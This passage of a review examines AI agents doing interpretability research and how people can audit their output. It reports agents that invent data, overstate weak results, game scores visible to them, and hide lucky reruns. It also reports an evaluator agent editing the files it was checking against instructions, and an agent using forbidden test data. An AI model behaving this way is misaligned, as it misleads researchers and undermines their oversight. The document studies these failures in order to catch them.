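Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran a much larger comparison in May 2026, reported in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. A language model wrote a one-shot explanation of a Gemma-2 feature and then revised it up to four times. To test each version, the agent wrote 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not. It then ranked all the versions on seven metrics:

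| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a language model can use the explanation to pick out the activating texts |
| Fuzzing | Whether a language model, given the explanation, agrees that highlighted tokens caused the activation |
| Surprisal | Whether a language model rates activating texts as a better fit to the explanation than other texts |
| Embedding similarity | Whether the explanation is closer in meaning to activating texts than to other texts |
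| p-value | Whether the feature activates significantly more on the prompts that should activate it |
| Cohen's d | How much more it activates on those prompts, in standard deviations |
| Coherence | How well a language model thinks the explanation fits the top examples |

The explanation with the best average rank won:

| Language model | One-shot won | A refined version won | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
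| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently beats the one-shot baseline. But each one-shot explanation was compared with up to four refined versions. Picking at random among five explanations, the one-shot explanation would win 20% of the time and one of the refined versions would win 80%. The Gemini and Claude results are close to these rates. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot explanation did better than chance. In layer 13, it won 39.1% of the time, more than twice as often as any single refined version.

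The 20% expected by chance is only a rough baseline because the refined versions often resemble one another. Four near-copies have fewer than four separate chances of winning, so a one-shot explanation of equal quality should win more than 20% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results could therefore include a modest real gain from refinement. A fairer test would also generate five one-shot explanations and choose the best using the same metrics.

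The scores are also noisy. The one-shot label for one feature was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, while the refined versions correctly described the activating texts as informal French. Prompts written to fit the best refined version activated the feature much more than the controls did (d = 2.53), while prompts written to fit the one-shot label showed no difference from the controls. But two other refined versions, with almost identical wording, had d values of 1.39 and −0.72, so chance will often determine which version scores highest.

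The agent also studied neurons in a weight-sparse transformer, a model trained to have mostly zero weights so that its neurons are easier to interpret. It found two of the four neurons that researchers had identified by hand in a circuit for closing quotation marks. Its explanations of 14 neurons averaged 75% accuracy, but the test included no one-shot explanations for comparison.

Refinement with GPT-4o mini cost 0.6 cents per feature, about 34 times as much as a one-shot explanation. A laboratory could easily afford this for thousands of features, and the expense would be worthwhile if the explanations were reliably better.

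### An agent that only tied

Parkhamchuk and Payne (SPAR research programme, autumn 2025) compared an agent with Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot pipeline. Delphi gives a language model 40 short texts that activate a feature and prompts it to describe what they have in common (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*).

Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features from Gemma-2-2B by hand and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were wrong, and three were hard to read. The other seven described the inputs to features that were easier to explain by their effect on the output.

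They designed the agent to fix these problems. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could write texts that should or should not activate a feature, change one element of a text at a time, look for counterexamples, and steer the model. Human experts explained the same features using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering. These are the average scores on 27 features, in per cent:

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which it scored best |
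|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

The agent was no better than Delphi on these scores, and it cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. It did correct some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi reported that one feature responds to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television.

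### Why careful human explanations scored worst

The experts tried to cover each feature's weaker activations as well as its strongest. Over 98% of activations fall outside the top examples, and these are much noisier, so an explanation that covers them needs more conditions. The language model that scores the explanation then has to apply those conditions correctly.

For one feature, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation, which scored 59%, was that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

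For example, suppose the test has 100 activating texts, 95 of which contain "so far", and 100 other texts, none of which do. Using Delphi's label, the scorer would classify 195 of the 200 correctly, or 97.5%. Covering the other two phrases could add at most 2.5 percentage points. But if the scorer misreads the longer explanation and accepts any text containing "to", it might wrongly accept 80 of the non-activating texts, which would lower the score to 120 out of 200, or 60%.

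The embedding scores support this interpretation. That test compares the meaning of the explanation with the meaning of each text, without using a language model to apply conditions, and the experts' explanations came within two points of Delphi's. Another human explanation, about grammatical words used in unusual ways, scored 30.5% on detection even though it had worked in manual tests. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the scorer must have applied the explanation in a way that was usually wrong.

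This does not prove that the human explanations were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them by criteria the experts had deliberately written to meet, and nobody knew the correct explanations. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, human explanations scored about the same as those from language models, so the low scores probably reflect how these experts wrote. A stronger scorer than Haiku 4.5 might also have handled the extra conditions better.

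The agent could check its own score during a run, and it learned to write explanations that raised that score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. In one run, it tested four theories over five rounds, then tried 45 rewordings of its answer, without running more experiments, to gain about two points. In several others, it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried different explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

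The agent rarely used steering, although Parkhamchuk and Payne had added it to find features defined by their effect on the output. About 15% of the features they examined were like this. One of them promotes next tokens related to applications. An expert's explanation of this effect scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%, so an agent trying to raise its score had no reason to report the effect.

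### What could reconcile the results?

Whether experiments appear to help depends a lot on how explanations are scored. SAGE's largest gain came on a test that resembles its own experiments, whereas Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent got no credit for causal tests under detection scoring. Small differences in such scores may also mean little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability and fully trained ones 0.90. Even on circuits with known answers, where scoring doesn't require predicting activations, removing HyVE's causal tests lowered its description scores only modestly.

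**Causal claims.** DAFI did much better on a score that rewards explanations of what a feature does:

output score = share of promoted tokens covered − penalty for suppressed tokens included

The evaluation gives more weight to larger changes in a token's score. DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, a method that describes the effects of an intervention without revising its answer. DAFI used over 150 times as many tokens. It also had access to its evaluation score as it worked, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on an independent test.

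For most features, an explanation of the inputs that activate them misses their effect on the model's output. Among 215 features whose input and output explanations both passed DAFI's tests, the two explanations had different meanings for 70.7%. One feature activates on text about tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The label "tourism" could get a perfect detection score without mentioning that effect.

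Whether experiments help may also depend on how hard the component is to interpret, but the evidence is mixed. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods on features that are hard to interpret. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the opposite pattern. Their agent beat Delphi only on features that respond mainly to a single token, by 91.6% to 89.5%, and fell slightly behind on the rest. Only five features were in the single-token group, so the difference could easily be chance.

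All of these comparisons scored sentences, so a language model had to interpret each explanation before anyone could test it. The experts' explanation of the "so far" feature would be easy to write as code:

```
def fires(tokens, i):
    return tokens[i:i+2] in [["so", "far"], ["thus", "far"], ["to", "date"]]
```

A computer would apply these conditions exactly and would never accept a text just because it contains "to". The code also makes it easier to notice a problem with the explanation. It checks the next token to decide whether the feature activates on "so", but Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activation can't depend on a later token. If the experts were right about where the feature activates, it must be responding to earlier words that make "far" likely. An agent could confirm this by replacing "far" with another word. The activation on "so" would not change, which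 would show that the program is wrong.

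## What do unsupervised agents get wrong, and does rerunning their code reveal it?

When an agent works alone, nobody else is there to catch a mistake like the one in the "so far" program. After several months of using agents for interpretability research, Goodfire's staff reported in October 2025 that the agents' errors tended to make results look better than they were.

When a bug or a blocked download kept them from finishing an experiment, some agents invented data and carried on. They typically justified this by saying that, without the dataset, they would plot the trend they expected it to show. Someone who saw only the plot could not tell that the data was invented.

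Other agents described weak results as positive. One example was an F1 score of 0.5, reported as "meaningful signal". The F1 score measures how well a classifier finds the positive cases:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of positive cases it finds. If half of all cases are positive, tossing a coin gives an F1 of 0.5, and answering "positive" every time gives 0.67. An agent might also test 100 inputs and base its write-up on the only one that worked.

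Agents also mistook bugs for discoveries, accepting results such as 100% accuracy without question. For example, if the code for an interpretability experiment mistakenly ran the original prompt instead of the altered one, activation patching would appear to restore the correct answer every time.

Goodfire did not count how often these errors happened, and it expected many of them to disappear as models improved. Some remained in June 2026, when OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the model sometimes cheats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

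### Why research has no pass-or-fail test

A programmer can write a unit test that gives a sorting function 3, 1, 2 and requires it to return 1, 2, 3. A coding agent can run a set of these tests and fix its program until they all pass. Nobody can write a test like this for the claim that an attention head copies names, because the correct answer isn't known before the experiment.

An unsupervised agent has to judge for itself when an experiment is finished and whether to believe the result. If an ablation has no effect, the component may be irrelevant, another component may be compensating for it, or the code may have ablated the wrong component. Goodfire believes that researchers learn from experience when to accept a null result and when to keep trying, and that current models lack this experience. Models also have far more public examples of good software to learn from than of well-run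 experiments.

Goodfire's main remedy was to have other agents act as critics. Some reviewed finished experiments, and others watched an agent at work and stepped in when it took shortcuts. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code by reading the transcript. But a critic that only reads the transcript cannot tell whether rerunning the code would produce the same numbers.

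### An evaluator that runs the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested an evaluator that does run the code. MechEvalAgent is a group of agents that run on Claude Code and work in Scribe, Goodfire's notebook software. The researchers gave it 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten of each type:

| Type | Who did the research | Examples |
|---|---|---|
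| Replication | An agent, given a hypothesis from published work | The IOI circuit; acronyms; modular addition |
| Open-ended study | An agent, given only a question and possible methods | How a model represents sarcasm; why it struggles to write an exact number of words |
| Human repository | Researchers who published their code | Editing facts stored in GPT; how models track characters' beliefs |

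The research agents had to provide a plan, their code, a walkthrough of the code and a final report. For the human-written repositories, Bai and colleagues took the goals, methods and claims from the accompanying papers.

MechEvalAgent then answered about 20 yes-or-no questions on each output. For coherence, it checked whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code carried out the plan, and whether the effects are large enough to matter. It also checked whether the researcher justified the main choices and reported a measure of uncertainty, such as error bars. Agents also had to follow their instructions.

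To test reproducibility, MechEvalAgent checks whether each block of code runs, does what it should and adds something new. A fresh session of the same model then repeats the experiment from the plan and the code, without seeing the report, so it cannot copy the original conclusions. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which should agree to within 5%.

The generalisation test is easier to pass. The finding has to hold for at least one example on another model and one new data example, and any new method has to work on one similar task. The evaluator gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

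### What the failure rates mean

Over 90% of the agents' outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Human repositories had similar problems, passing 78.9% of the checks, compared with 75.0% for the agents' replications and 75.7% for their open-ended studies. One human repository, for a method of erasing concepts from a model, had no code for two sets of experiments in its paper. Another contained a notebook that would not open because of a missing closing bracket.

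The question about uncertainty accounts for the whole 80% coherence failure rate. All 20 of the agents' studies and four of the ten human repositories failed it, which is 24 of 30 outputs. The 80% figure sounds worse than it is, because missing error bars are a real weakness but do not make a conclusion false.

More serious problems were less common. Seven outputs did not carry out everything in their plans, seven left important choices or conclusions unjustified, and two relied on effects too small to matter. The average failure rate across the five consistency questions was 27.3%. Combined with the rates for four of the questions, that average implies that only about one output in 30 failed the fifth by drawing conclusions that did not match its recorded results.

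The reproducibility figure also includes some minor faults. Agents often hit an error early on, such as an array of the wrong shape, and fixed it in the next block. Because the checklist covers each block of code, the first attempt can still count as a failure.

Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, so false alarms add up. If the evaluator wrongly failed each check in 3% of runs, a flawless output would have a 60% chance of at least one failure across ten reproducibility checks and three independent runs. Over 90% of outputs failed, but the share with results that nobody could reproduce may therefore be lower.

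### Three cases

The clearest contradiction came from an agent replicating the IOI circuit, in which GPT-2 small works out that "John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The agent measured how much of the model's preference for the right name its circuit kept when working alone:

retained performance = average score gap with the circuit ÷ score gap with the full model × 100

The score gap is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. A circuit that explains the behaviour should retain close to 100% of the full model's gap. The agent's circuit retained −4.2%, so if the full model scored "Mary" 3 points above "John", the circuit would score "John" about 0.13 points above "Mary". Either the circuit or the test was wrong, but the agent wrote that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

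Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. This is plausible because Claude Opus 4.1 could recite most of this circuit from memory.

In a replication on acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's scores and the full model's. MechEvalAgent repeated the analysis and got 0.72. The results differed because a line in the agent's code limited the analysis to the first 20 examples, and the agent had not disclosed this limit. MechEvalAgent had followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. All three of its runs found the discrepancy, but the human judge found nothing wrong.

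The mistake did not help the agent, since the full dataset gave a better result. The difference between the two values may also be noise. If the metric is an ordinary correlation across examples, its standard error with 20 examples is about 0.11, almost twice that difference. But a reader of the report would think the figure was much more certain than it was.

Another agent looked for the circuit that a model uses to recognise questions it cannot answer. To check its circuit, the agent removed it and compared the damage with the damage from removing randomly chosen components:

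relative importance = damage from removing the circuit ÷ damage from removing random components

If the circuit is important, this ratio should be well above 1. The agent ran a sensible control but ignored the result. The ratio was 0.73, meaning that removing random components did more damage, yet the agent still claimed that the circuit was important. MechEvalAgent pointed out the contradiction and noted that the agent had not justified the size of its final circuit. The human judge wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

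### Which problems does a rerun reveal?

An experiment can also be worthless without producing any suspicious numbers. Chenhao Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), about an earlier version of MechEvalAgent, describes an agent that claimed to have validated a circuit. In simplified form, its validation was:

```
def is_valid(node):
    return node in source_nodes
```

This checks only that a component is on the list the agent could choose from, so every component the agent picks from that list will pass. It never runs the subject model. Tan also found agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none.

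Running the same code again would not expose most of these problems:

| Problem | Result of rerunning the same code | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook that will not open | An error | Trying to run it |
| Correlation from only 20 examples | 0.66 again | Repeating the analysis from the plan |
| "Strongly supports" with −4.2% retained | −4.2% again | Comparing the report with the result |
| Circuit less important than random components | About 0.73 again | Comparing the report with the result |
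| Validation that only checks a list | A pass again | Reading the code |
| Ablations that never happened | No ablation results | Comparing the report with the code |

MechEvalAgent caught the IOI contradiction with its consistency checks, which do not run any code. A reader could have found the contradiction by comparing the report with the agent's own results. Rerunning code is most useful for finding broken files and missing steps. People usually discover a wrong analysis only by redoing it independently, as with the 20 examples.

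### How reliable is the evaluator?

Three of the study's authors answered the same checklist questions by hand, each for a different share of the outputs, and agreed with MechEvalAgent more than 80% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because most answers were passes. The humans answered about 20 questions for each of 30 outputs, roughly 600 in total, and found 87 issues. If each issue was one failed question, an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about 85% of the time.

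MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 issues (77%), which is better evidence because an evaluator that passed everything would have caught none. It also reported 51 issues that the humans had missed. The humans rated its explanations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, so they evidently considered most of the new issues reasonable.

Some of the new issues are probably minor. The humans agreed with MechEvalAgent about redundant code in only 30–40% of outputs, leaving about 20 disagreements on that question alone. In many of these, MechEvalAgent counted a block of code as redundant because an agent had copied it to run on different inputs, which the humans considered acceptable. The total of 51 new issues is also uncertain, because averages in an appendix imply about 137.

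In one study of how models represent uncertainty, a human judge criticised the agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without explanation. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only if the first one failed to load. But in a study of multilingual instructions, only the human noticed that the agent had presented one neuron's score of +0.13 as the average over the whole task, when it came from a single translation task.

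Bai and colleagues also tested two evaluators that could not run code. One read only the final report, and the other could read the plan and the code. Their agreement with the humans averaged about 45%, largely because they marked too many outputs as failures. They seem to have done this by default when they could not check whether something worked. This is good evidence that running code prevents false alarms, but it does not show that a careful reader would miss a contradiction like the −4.2%.

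### The evaluator makes similar mistakes

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, although it had been instructed not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. It also sometimes altered its copy of the code without mentioning it, or ran selected functions when told to run the exact code. If an evaluator's changes repair the code, it may report that broken research works.

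The agent also played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear, and it tended to give a pass when the checklist was ambiguous. Counting a failure in any of three runs makes up for some of this leniency but produces more false alarms. When Bai and colleagues required at least two runs to find a failure, agreement with the humans rose to 89.4%.

The human judgements are a weak standard to compare it with. The judges had helped design the study. Each output had only one judge, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. The judges rated the explanations from only one of the three runs. Tan said in his talk that the team did not know how to evaluate an evaluator, and this study only partly solves that problem.

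All the evaluating agents ran on Claude Code, which may have given them common blind spots. The generalisation checks are particularly uncertain. MechEvalAgent sometimes tested only whether early layers had a similar role in another model, which the human judges considered too shallow. All the failures on these checks were in human repositories, partly because their code was often written for one type of model.

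### What newer research agents get wrong

More recent agents complete more research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. However, work that looks finished can still need substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

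*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which agents exaggerated their results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had published but the models had not seen.

When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances at a lucky score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

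This kind of luck can easily look like progress. If a useless method is run ten times and its scores vary randomly, the best score will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. New runs with different random seeds would expose this, because their average would show no improvement. Reporting every run and how much the scores varied would also expose it. None of the 20 agent studies in Bai and colleagues' test had reported its uncertainty adequately.

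On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. Once Epoch excluded the reruns and allowed for the slower training, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models presented methods as new when their own reasoning showed they had taken them from existing work.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, scored higher by partly reimplementing that method, but did not disclose the source of the idea. Rerunning the code cannot reveal this kind of omission.

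Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much less misreporting. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' human authors then graded the agents' work as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

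One question was how to detect when data given to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, differs from what the model should expect. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no useful signal exists. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "proof by example". An interpretability agent could easily make the same mistake by testing a few attention heads and reporting that a model has no circuit for a task.

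The agents supplied a script that reproduced all their results, so a rerun would have confirmed the failed tests without showing that the conclusion was too broad. An AI reviewer had raised the same objection as Nguyen. But the agents generally responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

The agents avoided several of the errors that Goodfire described. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. When a test on another model for tabular data seemed to reverse the TabPFN finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent data.

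The evidence comes from only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's lead researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the researchers repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reported a negative finding honestly. In Epoch's test, the same model had left its reruns out of its write-up.

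The difference may come from the tasks. Epoch asked for a higher score, which made lucky reruns useful, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that expert reviewers would accept. Parkhamchuk and Payne's interpretability agent could check its own score and had also worked to raise it.

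## How can a few people audit thousands of machine-written artifacts?

Reviewers working by hand for Bai and colleagues took an average of 2.2 hours to check each research output, and often more than 3.35 hours when human researchers had written the code. At that average, one person would need 2,200 hours to check 1,000 outputs, more than a year of full-time work.

Each of those outputs was a whole study, and the judges had to reproduce its results. A single script or plot takes less time to check, but even at five minutes each, checking one program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in the program-synthesis study would take about 139 hours. In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam compared a Silico user to the head of a laboratory with a hundred graduate students. If each "student" finished one study a week, checking them all would take 220 hours a week, the full-time work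 of five or six people.

### Does unreviewed work stay harmless?

Goodfire calls this backlog validation debt and distinguishes two kinds. Software creates deep debt when agents write applications too complex for people to understand or change, so people have to keep using agents to maintain them. Goodfire considers the debt from experiments shallow, because researchers can pursue related questions even if nobody has reviewed the results.

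That is true only while nobody relies on those results. HyVE, for instance, assigned the right role to 79% of components at best. If an explanation of a larger circuit relies on five such roles, and the errors are independent, all five will be right about 31% of the time.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors of this kind in a research agent that works through a project in rounds. One occurred in a genetics project, where the agent had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, which put every gene starting with "CD" in one family. The mistake undermined that round's conclusion, and the researchers found it only in a later audit.

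In another project, the agent downloaded test data it had been told to avoid, and later rounds used predictions derived from it. An audit agent traced the problem to the round where it began. Because the system saves its code, data and reasoning at every step, the researchers were able to restore the project to the end of round 5 and rerun the later rounds with tighter restrictions. Interpretability agents could limit debt in the same way if each experiment listed the earlier results it relies on.

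### One notebook per experiment

Goodfire's agent keeps each experiment in its own dated notebook, so a reviewer has the code, results and reasoning together and can easily spot a number in the conclusion that no step produced. If the system also saves earlier versions, the reviewer can check whether the agent wrote its prediction before it saw the result.

But important numbers can still be hard to find in a notebook. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the reports of each of three systems and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditing agent then used each system's records to look for the altered claims. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the F1 score was 0.965 for DiscoveryAgent's records and lower for those of the other two systems.

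One of the others, Kosmos, supplies executed notebooks. In its report, the confusion rate between two rare classes had been changed from the correct 43% to 34%. Only five of nine audits noticed, because the correct value was in the output of a notebook step, not in the main results table. The third system left a folder of logs and scripts. All three audits missed that a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it had been removed from its report.

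When the auditors had only the reports, their average F1 scores were between 0.135 and 0.315. Half of the claims had been altered, so scores that low mean the auditors missed more than half of the alterations. Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent, so the comparison may favour it. Still, the individual misses suggest that an easy improvement would be to begin each notebook with a table of every reported number and the step that produced it.

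### Score everything, read some of it

A computer can test thousands of executable explanations on inputs the agent never saw, which catches explanations that fit poorly or fail to run. People can then read the ones that score worst and the ones that matter most, such as those that many later results rely on.

Using scores to choose which explanations to review misses those that predict well for the wrong reason, such as a cubic that matches a sine wave over a short range. It also stops working if the agent can see the score, as Parkhamchuk and Payne found when their agent reworded its answers to gain points. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of high-scoring explanations.

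Reading the 50 worst, the 50 most important and 60 random studies from a batch of 1,000 would take about 350 hours, instead of the 2,200 needed to read them all.

### Critics from another model family

MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to check an agent's study and about an hour to check a human-written repository. Many copies can run at once. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes similar agents that assessed 72 student research projects. They reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context.

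*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, so a critic from a different developer should help. It also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the best available critic may still share many errors with the model that wrote the artifact.

Adding more critics helps less than we might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

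effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges, this gives 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent ones and did no better than the best single judge. These judges only assessed text. Critics that run code can obtain new evidence, so their errors may be less correlated, but nobody seems to have measured this for interpretability research.

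Problems can also go unfixed after they are found. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tested eight models on 100 research tasks. In 660 of the 800 runs, it recorded that the agent knew of a problem but didn't correct it. In the TabPFN study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent's final review contained almost the same objection as the human expert's. A critic is more useful if its objections block a result until someone answers them.

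### Repeated runs and failed experiments

Running several copies of an agent independently on the same question catches accidents, such as a lucky random seed or a miscounted token position, but not mistakes that every copy makes. Suppose a run goes wrong by accident 10% of the time, and every copy gives the same wrong answer to another 10% of questions. Three runs will all go wrong by accident only 0.1% of the time, but they will still agree on a wrong answer to that other 10% of questions. Agreement is stronger evidence when the runs use different methods and language models, and when the name of a well-known circuit is hidden from the agents.

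These repeats are useful only if the agent reports all of them. If an agent tests 20 irrelevant attention heads at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Readers can allow for this only if they see all 20 results, not just the successful one.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that carry out and write up research automatically. They found that both chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, even when the training or validation results were weak. The systems also sometimes used only part of a dataset, or generated their own, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote.

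Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when also given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from the same research.

Failed experiments should therefore stay in the record, but thousands of failed notebooks are also hard to read. An index with one line per experiment, including the hypothesis and the result, would let a reviewer see how many attempts came before a success, though not which experiments the agent should have run but didn't.

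### How well do people find errors?

All of these methods leave some artifacts for people to read, and people miss a lot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which 203 reviewers found only about a third of the ten major errors in a scientific paper, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Machine-written work is no easier to check. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers saw short functions paired with assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's output is right. The programmers decided whether each assertion was correct.

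The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, averaging around 4 out of 5. The mistakes can be small. In one example from the paper, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion excludes all pairs with equal values, when it should only exclude comparing an entry with itself, so it fails on a list such as 1, 1, where the two numbers are as close as they can be.

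Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in AI-written data analyses. They warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who did best. No flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten participants missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Missing steps were harder to notice than wrong ones.

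Presenting the analysis as separate steps instead of ordinary paragraphs helped people notice one simple flaw. The AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this in the separate steps, compared with five of ten in the paragraphs.

Queen and colleagues tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors planted in an AI-written paper. Eight reviewers had an hour to look. The four with only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors, and the four who also had an audit agent and the project's saved records found 3.5. Access to the records may explain part of the difference, because the first group could not have found any errors that contradicted only those records.

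The group with the audit agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error. The other 19 may have been real problems or false alarms. In one session, the agent reported a numerical error but withdrew the claim after a reviewer used a figure to challenge it, so people need to check the agent's claims too.

### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers who can't read everything can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If a share p of a large batch contains errors, the chance of drawing 60 artifacts without one is

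(1 − p)⁶⁰

If reviewers check 60 random artifacts and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. If the rate were 4.9%, a sample of 60 would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. When a sample has no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

| Artifacts checked, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate | Time at 2.2 hours each |
|---|---|---|
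| 30 | 9.5% | 66 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 132 hours |
| 150 | 2.0% | 330 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 658 hours |

The limit applies only to the batch the sample came from. Changing the language model, the prompt or the type of component requires a new sample.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious errors. Suppose two studies in a batch of 1,000 contain invented data. A random sample of 60 will miss both 88% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to check 777 studies. They would do better to check every study that supports an important decision and run automatic tests for invented data on the rest.

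The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only a share s of them, the limit becomes

error rate < 4.9% ÷ s

If reviewers catch 49% of errors, the rate Kaufman and colleagues measured for incorrect assertions, finding none in a sample of 60 shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. If reviewers can't see a certain type of error, no sample is large enough to bound how often it occurs. For example, someone who reads only an agent's report will never notice that the code ablated the wrong head.

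### Plots

**Axes.** Suppose a bar chart shows that removing a head lowers accuracy from 98% to 95%. If the axis starts at 94%, the second bar is a quarter of the height of the first, and the head looks essential. *Why Change My Design* describes an experiment in which cut-off axes like this made differences look larger even when the chart included a visual hint of the cut. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) reports that chart code written by language models sometimes runs but filters the data wrongly or puts dates in the wrong order. Similarly, code that sorts layer numbers as text would plot layer 10 before layer 2.

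Plots of activations usually use PCA to choose which dimensions to show. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that PCA can show false structure and miss what is really there. If data vary smoothly over time or space, PCA produces waves even if nothing in the data repeats. The same could happen with activations that change smoothly as a number increases.

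*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the typical signs of these phantom oscillations. Each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves account for more of the variation. Applying PCA to equally smooth random data with no repeating pattern is a better control than shuffling the order of the data, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that causes the oscillations.

The opposite error is also possible. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) re-examined measurements of 88 fossil teeth. A published PCA plot showed a cluster, but other methods revealed a ring with no clear clusters. An agent that looked only at a PCA plot could miss a circle like the one for the days of the week.

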